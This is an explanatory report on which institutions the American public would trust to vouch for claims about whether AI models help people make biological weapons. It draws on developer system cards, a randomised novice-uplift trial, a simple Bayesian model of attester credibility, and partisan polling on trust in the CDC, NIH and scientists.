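# Whom the public believes about AI and biological weapons: trust in government science bodies as verifiers

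## AI biorisk claims and the bodies that could vouch for them

Since about 2023, AI companies, governments and academic researchers have published findings on whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, help people make biological weapons. An AI biorisk claim is a statement that a model does or does not materially help someone cause biological harm. These claims can affect which models companies release and what laws legislators pass, but very few of the people who hear them can check them. Developers and governments keep much of the evidence private because it is dangerous, so everyone else must rely on an attester, a body that has seen the private evidence and tells others what it shows. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats trust different institutions, so the choice of attester is also partisan. Each party's trust changes over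 time, and by 2026 trust in the federal health agencies had recently fallen most steeply among Democrats.

### Claims that a model helps

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with filters on hazardous biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted, and only a small number of vetted partners could use it. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026), the technical document it published with the two models, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could do with other available tools, such as an internet search.

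Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons capabilities. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon with catastrophic potential and then use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to new weapons, so that a well-funded team could get from design to use without recruiting one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

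Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, but it treats the model as if it does and applies the matching safeguards. A headline announcing that Claude can help amateurs build weapons would report this precaution as a measured result.

The evidence on CB-2 was mixed. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to work on a crop protection problem. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in the field, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign of CB-2 from any single test. However, expert testers found that the model rarely produced ideas they considered new and that it went ahead with plans even after detecting flaws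 in them. In a separate trial, five teams of three drew up catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. The company also could not test any of the biological designs in practice, so it could not tell whether they would work.

Few people were involved in these judgements. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the successor model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed that finding using only public evidence, noted that the tests with human experts may have involved fewer than ten of them, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A second panel of that size could plausibly reach the opposite conclusion.

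Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company again treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, reasoning that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below the CB-2 threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which makes the June and September findings harder to compare. Anthropic sets the threshold its own models are tested against and can change it, for good reasons or bad. A body vouching for a finding would have to state which version of the threshold it used.

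### A trial that found little effect

The largest public experiment on the question seems at first to point the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. The first group, of 76, had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Access to AI was the only planned difference between the groups, so the gap between their results is an estimate of the uplift from AI.

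Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus, using materials chosen for safety. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which was the share of each group that completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

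With only nine successes in all, the trial can't show that the models were useless for the purpose. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most notably in cell culture, a routine skill, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference just short of the usual bar for statistical significance. In an analysis added after the main one, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

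The trial had other limits. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate steps instead of a whole project. The models date from mid-2025, and those on sale in October 2026 are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

The trial is compatible with Anthropic's statement of June 2026. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners did at a laboratory bench with 2025 models, while Anthropic's testers judged, largely on paper, what people with more training could plan with a model about a year newer. People who hear only "AI helps" and "AI doesn't help" will think the experts disagree. Much of the work of a body vouching for these claims would be explaining whom the model helps, with what task, and compared with which other tools.

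### Why outsiders cannot check for themselves

Withheld evidence means test results or reports that developers or governments keep from the public because they are hazardous, classified or commercially confidential. For example, Anthropic hired or invited red-teamers, specialists who try to get harmful help from a model, to test Mythos 5. They rated the catastrophic scenarios they had produced with it as largely feasible, so publishing the transcripts would give those scenarios to anyone who wanted them. For government testers, the most useful comparison is with what real weapons programmes found hard, and much of that is secret. Companies also keep unreleased models and contract terms confidential.

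Some material has to stay private for the test to work. Anthropic used unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics for two of its biological tests, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. If the company released everything, as a sceptic might demand, future models could learn the answers in training, which would spoil later tests that used the same material.

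Open research is also screened before publication. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the Boston trial before authorising its publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and nothing in the trial suggests otherwise. Still, developers might welcome the finding that AI made little difference, and a suspicious reader could reasonably want someone else to confirm it.

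Outside organisations take part in developers' own tests. Anthropic credits the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several others for the biological work on Mythos 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design, which also ran the crop-protection exercise, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among those who examined the newer model before release. These organisations have seen evidence that the public has not. But most people have never heard of them, the developer chooses them, and readers of a system card get the developer's summary of their findings. Even an honest contractor in that position may be unable to reassure someone who distrusts the company, which is the reason for looking to public bodies and scientific panels.

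### The candidates

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, is the main US public health agency. The president nominates its director. Its scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens, and it helps regulate the other laboratories that do. But it would see an AI developer's test results only if the developer or another agency shared them.

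The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is in the same department, and the president also nominates its director. It is the government's largest funder of biomedical research and can call on experts in almost any branch of biology. In November 2024 it joined a federal task force on AI and national security, which gave it at least a formal way to get evidence about AI models.

A director of national intelligence, who answers to the president, coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency. The agencies hold classified information on what foreign states and terrorist groups are trying to do and where those efforts stall. No other American candidate for verifier has a better view of the threat, though knowing about attackers does not mean the agencies understand a particular AI model.

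The US institute is the AI testing unit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). Since 2024 it has made voluntary agreements with developers that let its staff test models before public release, so it can see withheld evidence directly.

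Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to British ministers. It also tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and it can work with Britain's security services. Its access varies by subject. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic lists UK AISI's tests under cybersecurity and alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend), but does not name the institute among the contributors to the biological tests. The institute may still have seen biological results, but a reader of the system card cannot assume it did.

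The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, non-profit bodies that advise the US government under an 1863 congressional charter. Existing members elect new ones. Volunteer committees write the reports, which federal agencies often request and pay for. A committee usually works from open sources, but one whose members hold security clearances can examine classified material.

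JASON is a small group of scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised the US government on technical questions since 1960. Its members choose their own successors. Many hold high security clearances, so a sponsoring agency can show them nearly anything. The sponsor also has a large say in what they study and whether anyone else reads the result.

### Competence, freedom and belief

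To ask which of these bodies is the most trustworthy is to run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the attester is competent. Judging a claim like the one about Mythos 5 takes knowledge of biology, skill in drawing out what a model can do, and a sense of what would-be attackers lack. None of the candidates is obviously strong in all three. CDC scientists might see that a plan would fail in the laboratory but not know whether the testers had pushed the model hard enough. Staff at the US institute might be able to judge the testing but not the biology. The combination matters because, in Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific work out of a language model takes expertise in both the science and the models. Competence also depends on access, since even an eminent virologist cannot vouch for a claim after reading only the system card.

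It also matters whether the verifying body is free to report what it found. An agency director whom the president can dismiss has reason to be cautious, as does a testing institute that needs developers' consent. A panel whose sponsor controls the release of its report may be unable to disclose its findings. Pressure can lead a body to understate or overstate the risk. A government that wants to promote its AI industry may prefer to hear that the risk is small, while an agency seeking a larger budget may prefer to find that it is large.

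Polls and experiments can measure whether a given audience believes the attester. That belief need not follow from the attester's access to the evidence or ability to assess it. Most voters have never heard of JASON, so its word may carry little weight with them however good its work is. The opposite failure, in which a trusted agency vouches for test results it has not seen or cannot assess, does more damage. People will believe a claim that may be false, and if the claim proves false, they will have less reason to believe the agency about the next model.

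## How the source of a statement changes whether it is believed

Political scientists have worked out when it makes sense for people to learn from a speaker whose claims they cannot check, and experimenters have tested how closely real listeners behave that way.

### Learning from someone you cannot check

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the American political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins model a voter who must choose between two options after a speaker tells her which is better. The speaker may be lying, and she is unsure what he knows and what he wants. The main result, as Lupia (2004) later presented it, is that without other influences the speaker can persuade her only if she thinks he knows the answer and wants the same thing she does. Because both conditions depend on her perceptions, an honest expert will not persuade people who think he is ignorant or has opposing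 interests.

A listener who doesn't already trust a speaker may still believe him if someone can verify the statement, if he faces a penalty for lying, or if the listener sees him go to trouble or expense that would make little sense unless he meant it. Jurors, for example, often believe witnesses they have never met, because lawyers cross-examine those witnesses and lying under oath is a crime.

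An attester gets less help of this kind, because the public cannot cross-examine it about transcripts that nobody may publish, and a press release is not sworn testimony. But its leaders could repeat the finding under oath to a congressional committee, or a second body could examine the same evidence. Either would give people who don't know the attester some reason to believe the finding.

Shared interests also matter less than they seem to. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) models a rational decision maker who has only imperfect advice, and shows that a biased adviser can be especially informative. Suppose a minister is inclined to build a dam and consults an engineer who loves dams. If he recommends building it, she learns little. If he advises against it, the evidence must have been bad enough to overcome his enthusiasm, and she may well change her mind. *When biased advice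 is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

The engineer's warning is a statement against expected bias, a finding that runs against what listeners think the speaker would prefer to say.

### A model of a suspected attester

A simple probability model shows how much an attester's perceived independence could matter. Suppose the attester will announce either "serious uplift" or "no serious uplift", and a listener believes there is a probability h that it is independent. An independent attester gives the right answer with probability a. One that is not independent always says "no serious uplift", perhaps because the government that funds it wants to promote AI.

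If there really is no serious uplift, the listener expects to hear "no serious uplift" from an independent attester with probability a, and from a biased one every time. Together that makes ha + 1 − h. If there is serious uplift, an independent attester says "no serious uplift" only by mistake, with probability 1 − a, while a biased one still says it every time. That makes h(1 − a) + 1 − h. By Bayes' rule, hearing "no serious uplift" multiplies the odds of that claim by the first figure divided by the second:

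(ha + 1 − h) / (h(1 − a) + 1 − h)

In this model, only an independent attester ever says "serious uplift". Suppose the listener thinks the attester is independent with probability h, and an independent attester is right with probability a. The listener then expects to hear "serious uplift" with probability ha if it is true and h(1 − a) if it is false. The h cancels in the ratio of these probabilities, so hearing the statement multiplies the listener's odds of serious uplift by a / (1 − a).

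If an independent attester is right 90% of the time and the listener starts at 50%, the model gives these results:

| Listener's belief that the attester is independent (h) | "No serious uplift" multiplies the odds of that claim by | Belief in it rises from 50% to | "Serious uplift" multiplies the odds of that claim by | Belief in it rises from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
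| 90% | 4.8 | 83% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 52% | 9 | 90% |

A verifier biased toward reassurance would report a reassuring finding whatever the evidence showed, so a listener who hears one can't be sure the verifier is independent. Such a verifier would never announce an alarming finding, which means that any verifier who does must be independent and can be wrong only through an honest mistake.

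Even at full weight, a statement of "serious uplift" may not convince everyone. A listener who began by thinking serious uplift only 10% likely would end at 50%. A listener with the opposite suspicion, that an agency exaggerates dangers to win a larger budget, will discount "serious uplift" and give "no serious uplift" its full weight.

What an attester says also changes how much people trust it. Suppose two listeners both think the attester is 50% likely to be independent, but one thinks serious uplift is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely. After the attester reports "no serious uplift", the first listener thinks it is 21% likely to be independent and the second thinks it is 43% likely. Neither has reasoned badly, and their trust differs because they started with different beliefs about uplift.

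h cancels only if a biased attester never says "serious uplift", which is a strong assumption. If a biased attester says it one time in ten regardless of the truth, the multiplier for a listener at h = 50% falls from 9 to 5. This matters for companies' own claims. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers looks like an admission against its own interest to a reader who expects companies to play down danger, but not to one who suspects Anthropic of advertising how powerful its models are.

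The model also leaves out that real findings are rarely a plain yes or no, and that real listeners skim and forget. Its attester does not plan ahead, whereas a real one might occasionally issue an alarming finding to gain credibility. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who must weigh an adviser's knowledge, bias and willingness to tell the truth. They find that the leader will replace even a better-informed adviser if the adviser's bias grows large enough.

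Finally, the multiplier never falls below 1, so nobody in the model becomes less convinced of a claim because a distrusted body made it, although real people sometimes do.

### Corrections from unlikely speakers

Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested the idea on a false rumour that the 2010 US health reform would require elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010 he surveyed 1,701 American adults online and randomly assigned them to five groups. The control group read nothing. A second group read a news story containing the rumour, and a third read the same story with a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older people. The last two groups read the story and the correction, plus a quotation rejecting the rumour, which came from a Republican senator in one group and a Democratic congressman in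 the other. The Republican was the unlikely speaker because his party opposed the reform.

In the full sample, 58% of people rejected the rumour after the Republican's correction, 57% after the non-partisan correction alone and 54% after the Democrat's, compared with 45% after the rumour with no correction. The differences among the three corrections were well within what chance could produce.

Berinsky puts more weight on the 55% of participants who passed two attention checks, because careless readers could easily miss who gave the last quotation. In this group, 69% rejected the rumour after the Republican's correction, compared with 60% after each of the other corrections. This difference was also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068 against the non-partisan correction and 0.147 against the Democrat's). The Republican's correction was the most effective one among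 both Democrats and Republicans, though those groups were too small to support firm conclusions. About a week later, rejection in the Republican-correction group had fallen by around 10 points, and the differences between the five groups were no longer significant.

The best-known experiment on unlikely speakers gives the theory only modest support. It also tested the Republican only alongside two neutral organisations, so it cannot show how persuasive he would have been alone.

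*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, which compared two ways of answering false claims of election fraud. Some participants read corrections from credible sources speaking against their own interest. Others read "prebunking" messages, which warned that people would make false claims about coming elections and explained how officials keep the vote secure. According to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, 2,643 people took part in the first US study, before the 2022 midterm elections, and 2,949 in Brazil after its presidential election that year. Both approaches restored some confidence, and prebunking worked better in both countries.

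In a third experiment, with 2,030 Americans, messages that left out the warning about conspiracies did better than messages that included it, which suggests that the plain facts about election security accounted for much of the effect. An attester could fairly easily provide similar facts about its own work. It can't publish a dangerous transcript, but it can usually explain who ran the tests, how hard they pushed the model and what would have counted as failure. On this evidence, such an explanation might help more than an unexpected spokesman.

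### Party leaders and health agencies

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could compare politicians with health authorities as messengers. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, report ten experiments on messages about vaccines and masks, with 85,191 respondents between 2020 and 2022. They cite earlier research showing that when a politician backs a policy, support for it rises in the politician's own party and falls in the other.

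In October 2020 the researchers asked 14,946 people whether they would take a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine, and varied who endorsed it. An endorsement from President Trump lowered the share who said they would by 9.2 percentage points on average, though it encouraged strong Republicans while putting off Democrats. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

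The model cannot explain why Democrats became less willing to take a vaccine after Trump praised it. A Democrat who thought he would praise any vaccine before an election should have ignored his praise. Those who became less willing must have treated it as a bad sign about the vaccine, or disliked the idea of agreeing with him.

In spring 2021 the researchers tested eight endorsements, including Trump's, on 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. None clearly helped on average, and reactions differed little by party. President Biden's endorsement lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 9.7 points and former President Obama's by 10.9. Fauci's effect had also turned slightly negative, but it was not statistically significant. By then most people who were easy to persuade had already been vaccinated, so the two rounds are hard to compare.

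Baxter-King and colleagues found that attributing a mask policy to the CDC raised support for it. In June 2021 they asked 30,857 people about masks in indoor public places. One option was to let vaccinated people stop wearing masks while unvaccinated people continued, and half of the respondents saw the words "Following CDC recommendations" next to it. Those words raised support for that option from about 24% to 30%, and moved Republicans and Democrats by the same amount. By September the CDC had gone back to recommending masks for everyone. When the researchers repeated the test that month, the same words raised support for the stricter rule by only 1.5 points, from 68%.

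The model could explain the difference if people expect a health agency to be cautious, because permission to take off a mask would then go against the agency's expected bias, unlike an instruction to keep it on. But the stricter rule was already popular, which left fewer people to persuade, so the comparison proves little. The more useful finding is that in 2021 a public health agency could still shift attitudes in both parties in the same direction. However, participants reported attitudes towards a rule, which is not quite the same as believing a factual claim about evidence they had not seen.

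### When a scientific source takes sides

A trusted source can also damage its own credibility. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang randomly assigned half of 4,260 Americans to read about the endorsement and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

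Among Trump supporters, news of *Nature*'s endorsement lowered trust that the journal was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). That was more than twice the gap between Trump and Biden supporters in the control group. Trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

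The endorsement also changed which articles people asked for. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, from a choice of sources. In the control group, 37.1% of Trump supporters asked for the one from *Nature*. Among Trump supporters who read about the endorsement, the share was 14.2 points lower, and they also became slightly less trusting of US scientists in general. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis on the original data and confirmed the harm to the journal, but found weaker evidence of harm to scientists as a whole. Neither study shows whether the damage lasted, because Zhang surveyed people only once.

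Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened, as one would expect if the first group were learning something new about the journal's loyalties. In the model's terms, the endorsement lowered h.

Taking a position on policy may be safer. Zhang contrasts his result with an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. An attester might therefore be able to recommend safeguards for a model without losing much credibility, so long as it stays out of elections.

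Zhang also showed participants a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement trusted the journal much less, but they were about as likely to accept the scientific consensus as those who had not read about it, perhaps because they had made up their minds about climate change long before.

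*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025) found a similar pattern for proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On scales from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for the technology was only about 0.4 points higher in each group with a messenger from their own party. A large gap in trust between two sources in a poll may therefore exaggerate the gap in how many people would believe them.

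### Whether partisans reject unwelcome findings from anyone

Some evidence suggests that partisans reject findings they dislike no matter who delivers them, in which case the source would not matter. Berinsky cites an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which some conservatives read a correction saying that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction. Those who read it were more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed them than conservatives who did not.

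But partisans who suspect a source can behave just like partisans who are stubborn. Bad news about a candidate sometimes strengthens his supporters' good opinion of him, and Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) show in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* that this can happen even among rational voters who suspect the source. If suspicion explains the effect, these voters should be more receptive to a source they do not suspect.

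The larger experiments mostly count against the objection. Baxter-King and colleagues found that when factual information about COVID-19 and vaccines had an effect, it moved strong Republicans and strong Democrats in the same direction by similar amounts. Some of their messages had no effect on anyone, and some of the tests were too imprecise to rule out a partisan difference of 10 points. In all three studies in *Is trust a zero-sum game?* (2025), Republicans trusted mainstream sources less than Democrats did, but more than they trusted sources that opposed the mainstream.

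European evidence raises a different doubt, that the source matters less than the theory predicts. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (2024) tested warnings and corrections about misleading articles in four EU countries. Some named the European Commission as their source and others named no source. The messages roughly halved the odds that a reader would strongly agree with the false claim, whether or not they named a source.

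On balance, partisans respond to unwelcome facts, and changing the speaker usually changes their response by a few percentage points. Most of the large effects in these experiments are negative and come from politicians or from a journal that had joined a campaign. Someone choosing who will vouch for a statement should probably focus more on avoiding a partisan source than on finding a surprising one.

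None of these experiments concerned AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people, but it compared themes rather than sources. It found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Nobody seems to have published the more useful experiment for this question, which would keep the wording of an AI biorisk claim fixed and vary only the name of whoever vouches for it. Such an experiment might well find larger effects than Berinsky did. He expected his effects to be small because participants had already heard so much about the health reform, and far fewer people have a settled opinion on whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus.

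## Measuring trust in health agencies and scientists, by party

Two national polls in early 2026 found that about half of American adults trusted the CDC, but they disagreed on which party trusted it more. KFF (2026), a non-profit health research organisation, found in January that 47% of adults trusted the agency, with more trust among Democrats (55%) than Republicans (43%). *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, found in the spring that 50% did, with about twice as much trust among Republicans (67%) as Democrats (34%).

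KFF's figures suggest that the CDC would be a mediocre verifier for everyone, while the other poll's figures suggest it would be a fairly good one for Republicans and a very bad one for Democrats. Unrepresentative samples probably don't explain the difference, because both polls drew most or all of their respondents from the same panel, which the research firm SSRS recruits at random. The questions, however, differed a good deal.

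### KFF on vaccine information

KFF asks how much people trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines, and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount" as trusting it. It interviewed 1,426 adults between 13 and 20 January 2026. The margin of error was plus or minus 3 percentage points for all adults. It was 6 points for each party, because the poll included only 473 Democrats and 367 Republicans.

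KFF's series begins in March 2020, when 85% of adults and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC, according to *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025). By September 2023, only 40% of Republicans did. The drop is partly due to changes in the question, which was about the new coronavirus in 2020, then COVID-19 vaccines, and later vaccines in general. Someone can trust what the CDC says about how a virus spreads but doubt what it says about a vaccine.

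Comparisons are safer from September 2023 onwards. The April 2025 figures below come from the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*, and the September 2025 figures from Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*, both reporting KFF's polls.

| KFF poll | Democrats who trust the CDC on vaccines | Republicans who trust the CDC on vaccines | Partisan gap |
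|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| April 2025 | 70% | 51% | 19 points |
| September 2025 | 64% | 39% | 25 points |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% | 12 points |

The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who trust the CDC shrank by three-quarters. This doesn't help anyone hoping to use the CDC as an attester, because the gap narrowed mostly through a 33-point drop among Democrats, while Republicans gained three points. Trust among independents also fell, from 61% to 46%, TechTarget reports.

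Small changes in the table are weak evidence of a real shift. If each poll has a 6-point margin of error for a party, the change between two polls has a margin of about 8.5 points. The nine-point fall among Democrats between September 2025 and January 2026 barely exceeds that, and the four-point rise among Republicans could easily be chance.

### Harvard and de Beaumont on health recommendations

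Harvard and de Beaumont asked 2,205 adults between 19 March and 1 April 2026 how much they trusted the CDC's recommendations "to improve health in general". Respondents could answer "a great deal", "somewhat", "not too much" or "not at all", and the first two count as trust. The margin of error for the whole sample is 2 percentage points.

They compare their results with *A View from 100 Days* (2025), a March 2025 poll of 3,343 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. Over the year, trust in the CDC fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents. Among Republicans it rose from 63% to 67%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

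The 58-point fall is too large to be sampling error, but the questionnaire may have exaggerated it. In 2025, people rated the CDC at the start of the survey, before any mention of President Trump. In 2026, they first recalled how much they had trusted it before his current term. They then read that new people had come in to lead the federal health agencies under his administration, and said whether this had made them trust the agencies more or less. Among Democrats, 85% said less, and 52% of Republicans said more. They rated the CDC as it is now only after answering these questions. Democrats who had just reported losing trust may have rated it lower to stay consistent, and Republicans who had reported gaining trust may have rated it higher.

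KFF's polls give some reason to suspect this. In spring 2025 Democrats' trust was 22 points higher in the Harvard and de Beaumont poll than in KFF's, and a year later it was 21 points lower, though neither poll had changed its subject. The new question order is at least as plausible an explanation as the alternatives, which are that Democrats lost faith in general health advice much faster than in vaccine information, or that trust dropped sharply in the two months between the 2026 polls.

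The 34% is still useful as a rough measure of Democrats' trust in the CDC just after they are reminded who runs it. If the CDC vouched for a claim about an AI model, the news would probably come from a director Trump had chosen, in a report that mentioned him. The figure with the reminder might then be the better forecast of Democrats' trust.

### Why the Republican figures are 24 points apart

Part of the difference comes from who counts as a Republican. KFF counts people who only lean towards a party as independents, while Harvard and de Beaumont include them in the party. KFF found that 28% of adults called themselves Republicans and another 12% leaned that way. Even if all the leaners trusted the CDC, trust in the combined group would reach only 60%, so something else must also contribute to the difference.

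The answer scales differ too. Among Republicans, 17% said they trusted the CDC's recommendations "a great deal" and 50% said "somewhat", for a total of 67%. "Somewhat" may take less conviction than KFF's "a fair amount".

The subject of the question probably matters more, because Republicans are likely to express less trust in a health agency when asked about vaccines than when asked about "health in general". In KFF's January poll, 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children, compared with 79% of Democrats. "Health in general" includes diet, and 83% of Republicans supported the administration's new dietary guidelines.

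Even so, the difference in subject can't explain everything. In KFF's polling dashboard, as updated in July 2026, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans trust the CDC or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, for health information. So when KFF asks about health information instead of vaccines, the Democrats' lead disappears, but Republicans don't gain a 33-point lead. The reminders about Trump could account for much of the rest, and so could the word "recommendations", which sounds more like policy than "information" does.

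An attester would be providing information, so KFF's wording is closer to what it would be asking of people. Its usual subject is not.

### The other health agencies

The 2026 poll by Harvard and de Beaumont used the same scale for many other bodies. The table combines people who trusted each body's health recommendations "a great deal" or "somewhat".

| Body | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
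|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 50% | 34% | 47% | 67% |
| FDA | 53% | 37% | 49% | 71% |
| NIH | 53% | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| State health department | 66% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Local health department | 70% | 77% | 62% | 66% |
| University scientists and researchers | 78% | 87% | 78% | 69% |
| Doctors | 88% | 91% | 76% | 89% |

The three federal agencies do very different work, and the NIH rarely tells the public to do anything. Yet their figures are within five points of each other in every column, which suggests that many people were rating the administration and not the agency. There is little sign that the NIH has a separate reputation as the more purely scientific agency. KFF's figures for the FDA moved much like its figures for the CDC. Between September 2023 and spring 2025, trust in the FDA's vaccine information fell from 86% to 67% among Democrats and rose from 42% to 52% among Republicans,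 according to the local news site WYDaily (2025).

State and local health departments have much smaller partisan gaps, 7 and 11 points. But trust in state departments fell from 80% to 66% in a year, and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%, although Trump does not appoint the heads of either. Among Democrats, 70% now trust their state department, while 89% recalled trusting it before 2025. Memory is unreliable, and the reminders about Trump may also have affected these answers. Still, distrust of the federal agencies seems to have spread to other health agencies.

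Doctors are the most trusted, but family doctors and state health departments have no more access to a developer's test results than the public does. Most of the bodies that both parties trust on health could act as attesters only if someone gave them the evidence and the expertise to judge it.

### Scientists

In October 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,111 adults about their confidence in various groups of people to act in the public's best interests, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. It asked only 2,565 of them about "scientists", so the margin for each party is about 3.5 points. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

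The Democratic figure has stayed between 86% and 91% in every survey since 2019. The Republican figure fell from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021 and has since stayed between 61% and 66%. The gap has been broadly stable for four years, even though a change of president reversed the parties' opinions of the CDC.

Harvard and de Beaumont's figures for university scientists, 87% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans, are close to Pew's despite the different wording. That makes this result more reliable than any of the polls' findings about the CDC. Republicans trusted university scientists about as much as they trusted the CDC, while Democrats trusted the scientists 53 points more. On these numbers, many more Democrats, and almost as many Republicans, would trust a panel of university scientists if it replaced a federal health agency.

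The party gap is wider when only strong confidence is counted: 44% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans had "a great deal" of confidence in scientists. Pew's question is about motives, so it measures whether people think scientists are honest more than whether they think scientists are right. "Scientists" is also a broad term, and some people who expressed confidence in them may have less in virologists, given the dispute over where COVID-19 came from.

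### Why trust changed

One explanation is that the pandemic did lasting damage to Republican trust. If so, that trust should have dropped in 2020 and 2021 and stayed down whoever was president. Pew's figures for scientists fit this well. Republican confidence fell eight points between April and November 2020, while Trump was still in office, and another 14 by the end of 2021, after Biden had taken office and the vaccination campaign had begun. It did not recover when Trump returned, standing at 66% in October 2024 and 65% a year later.

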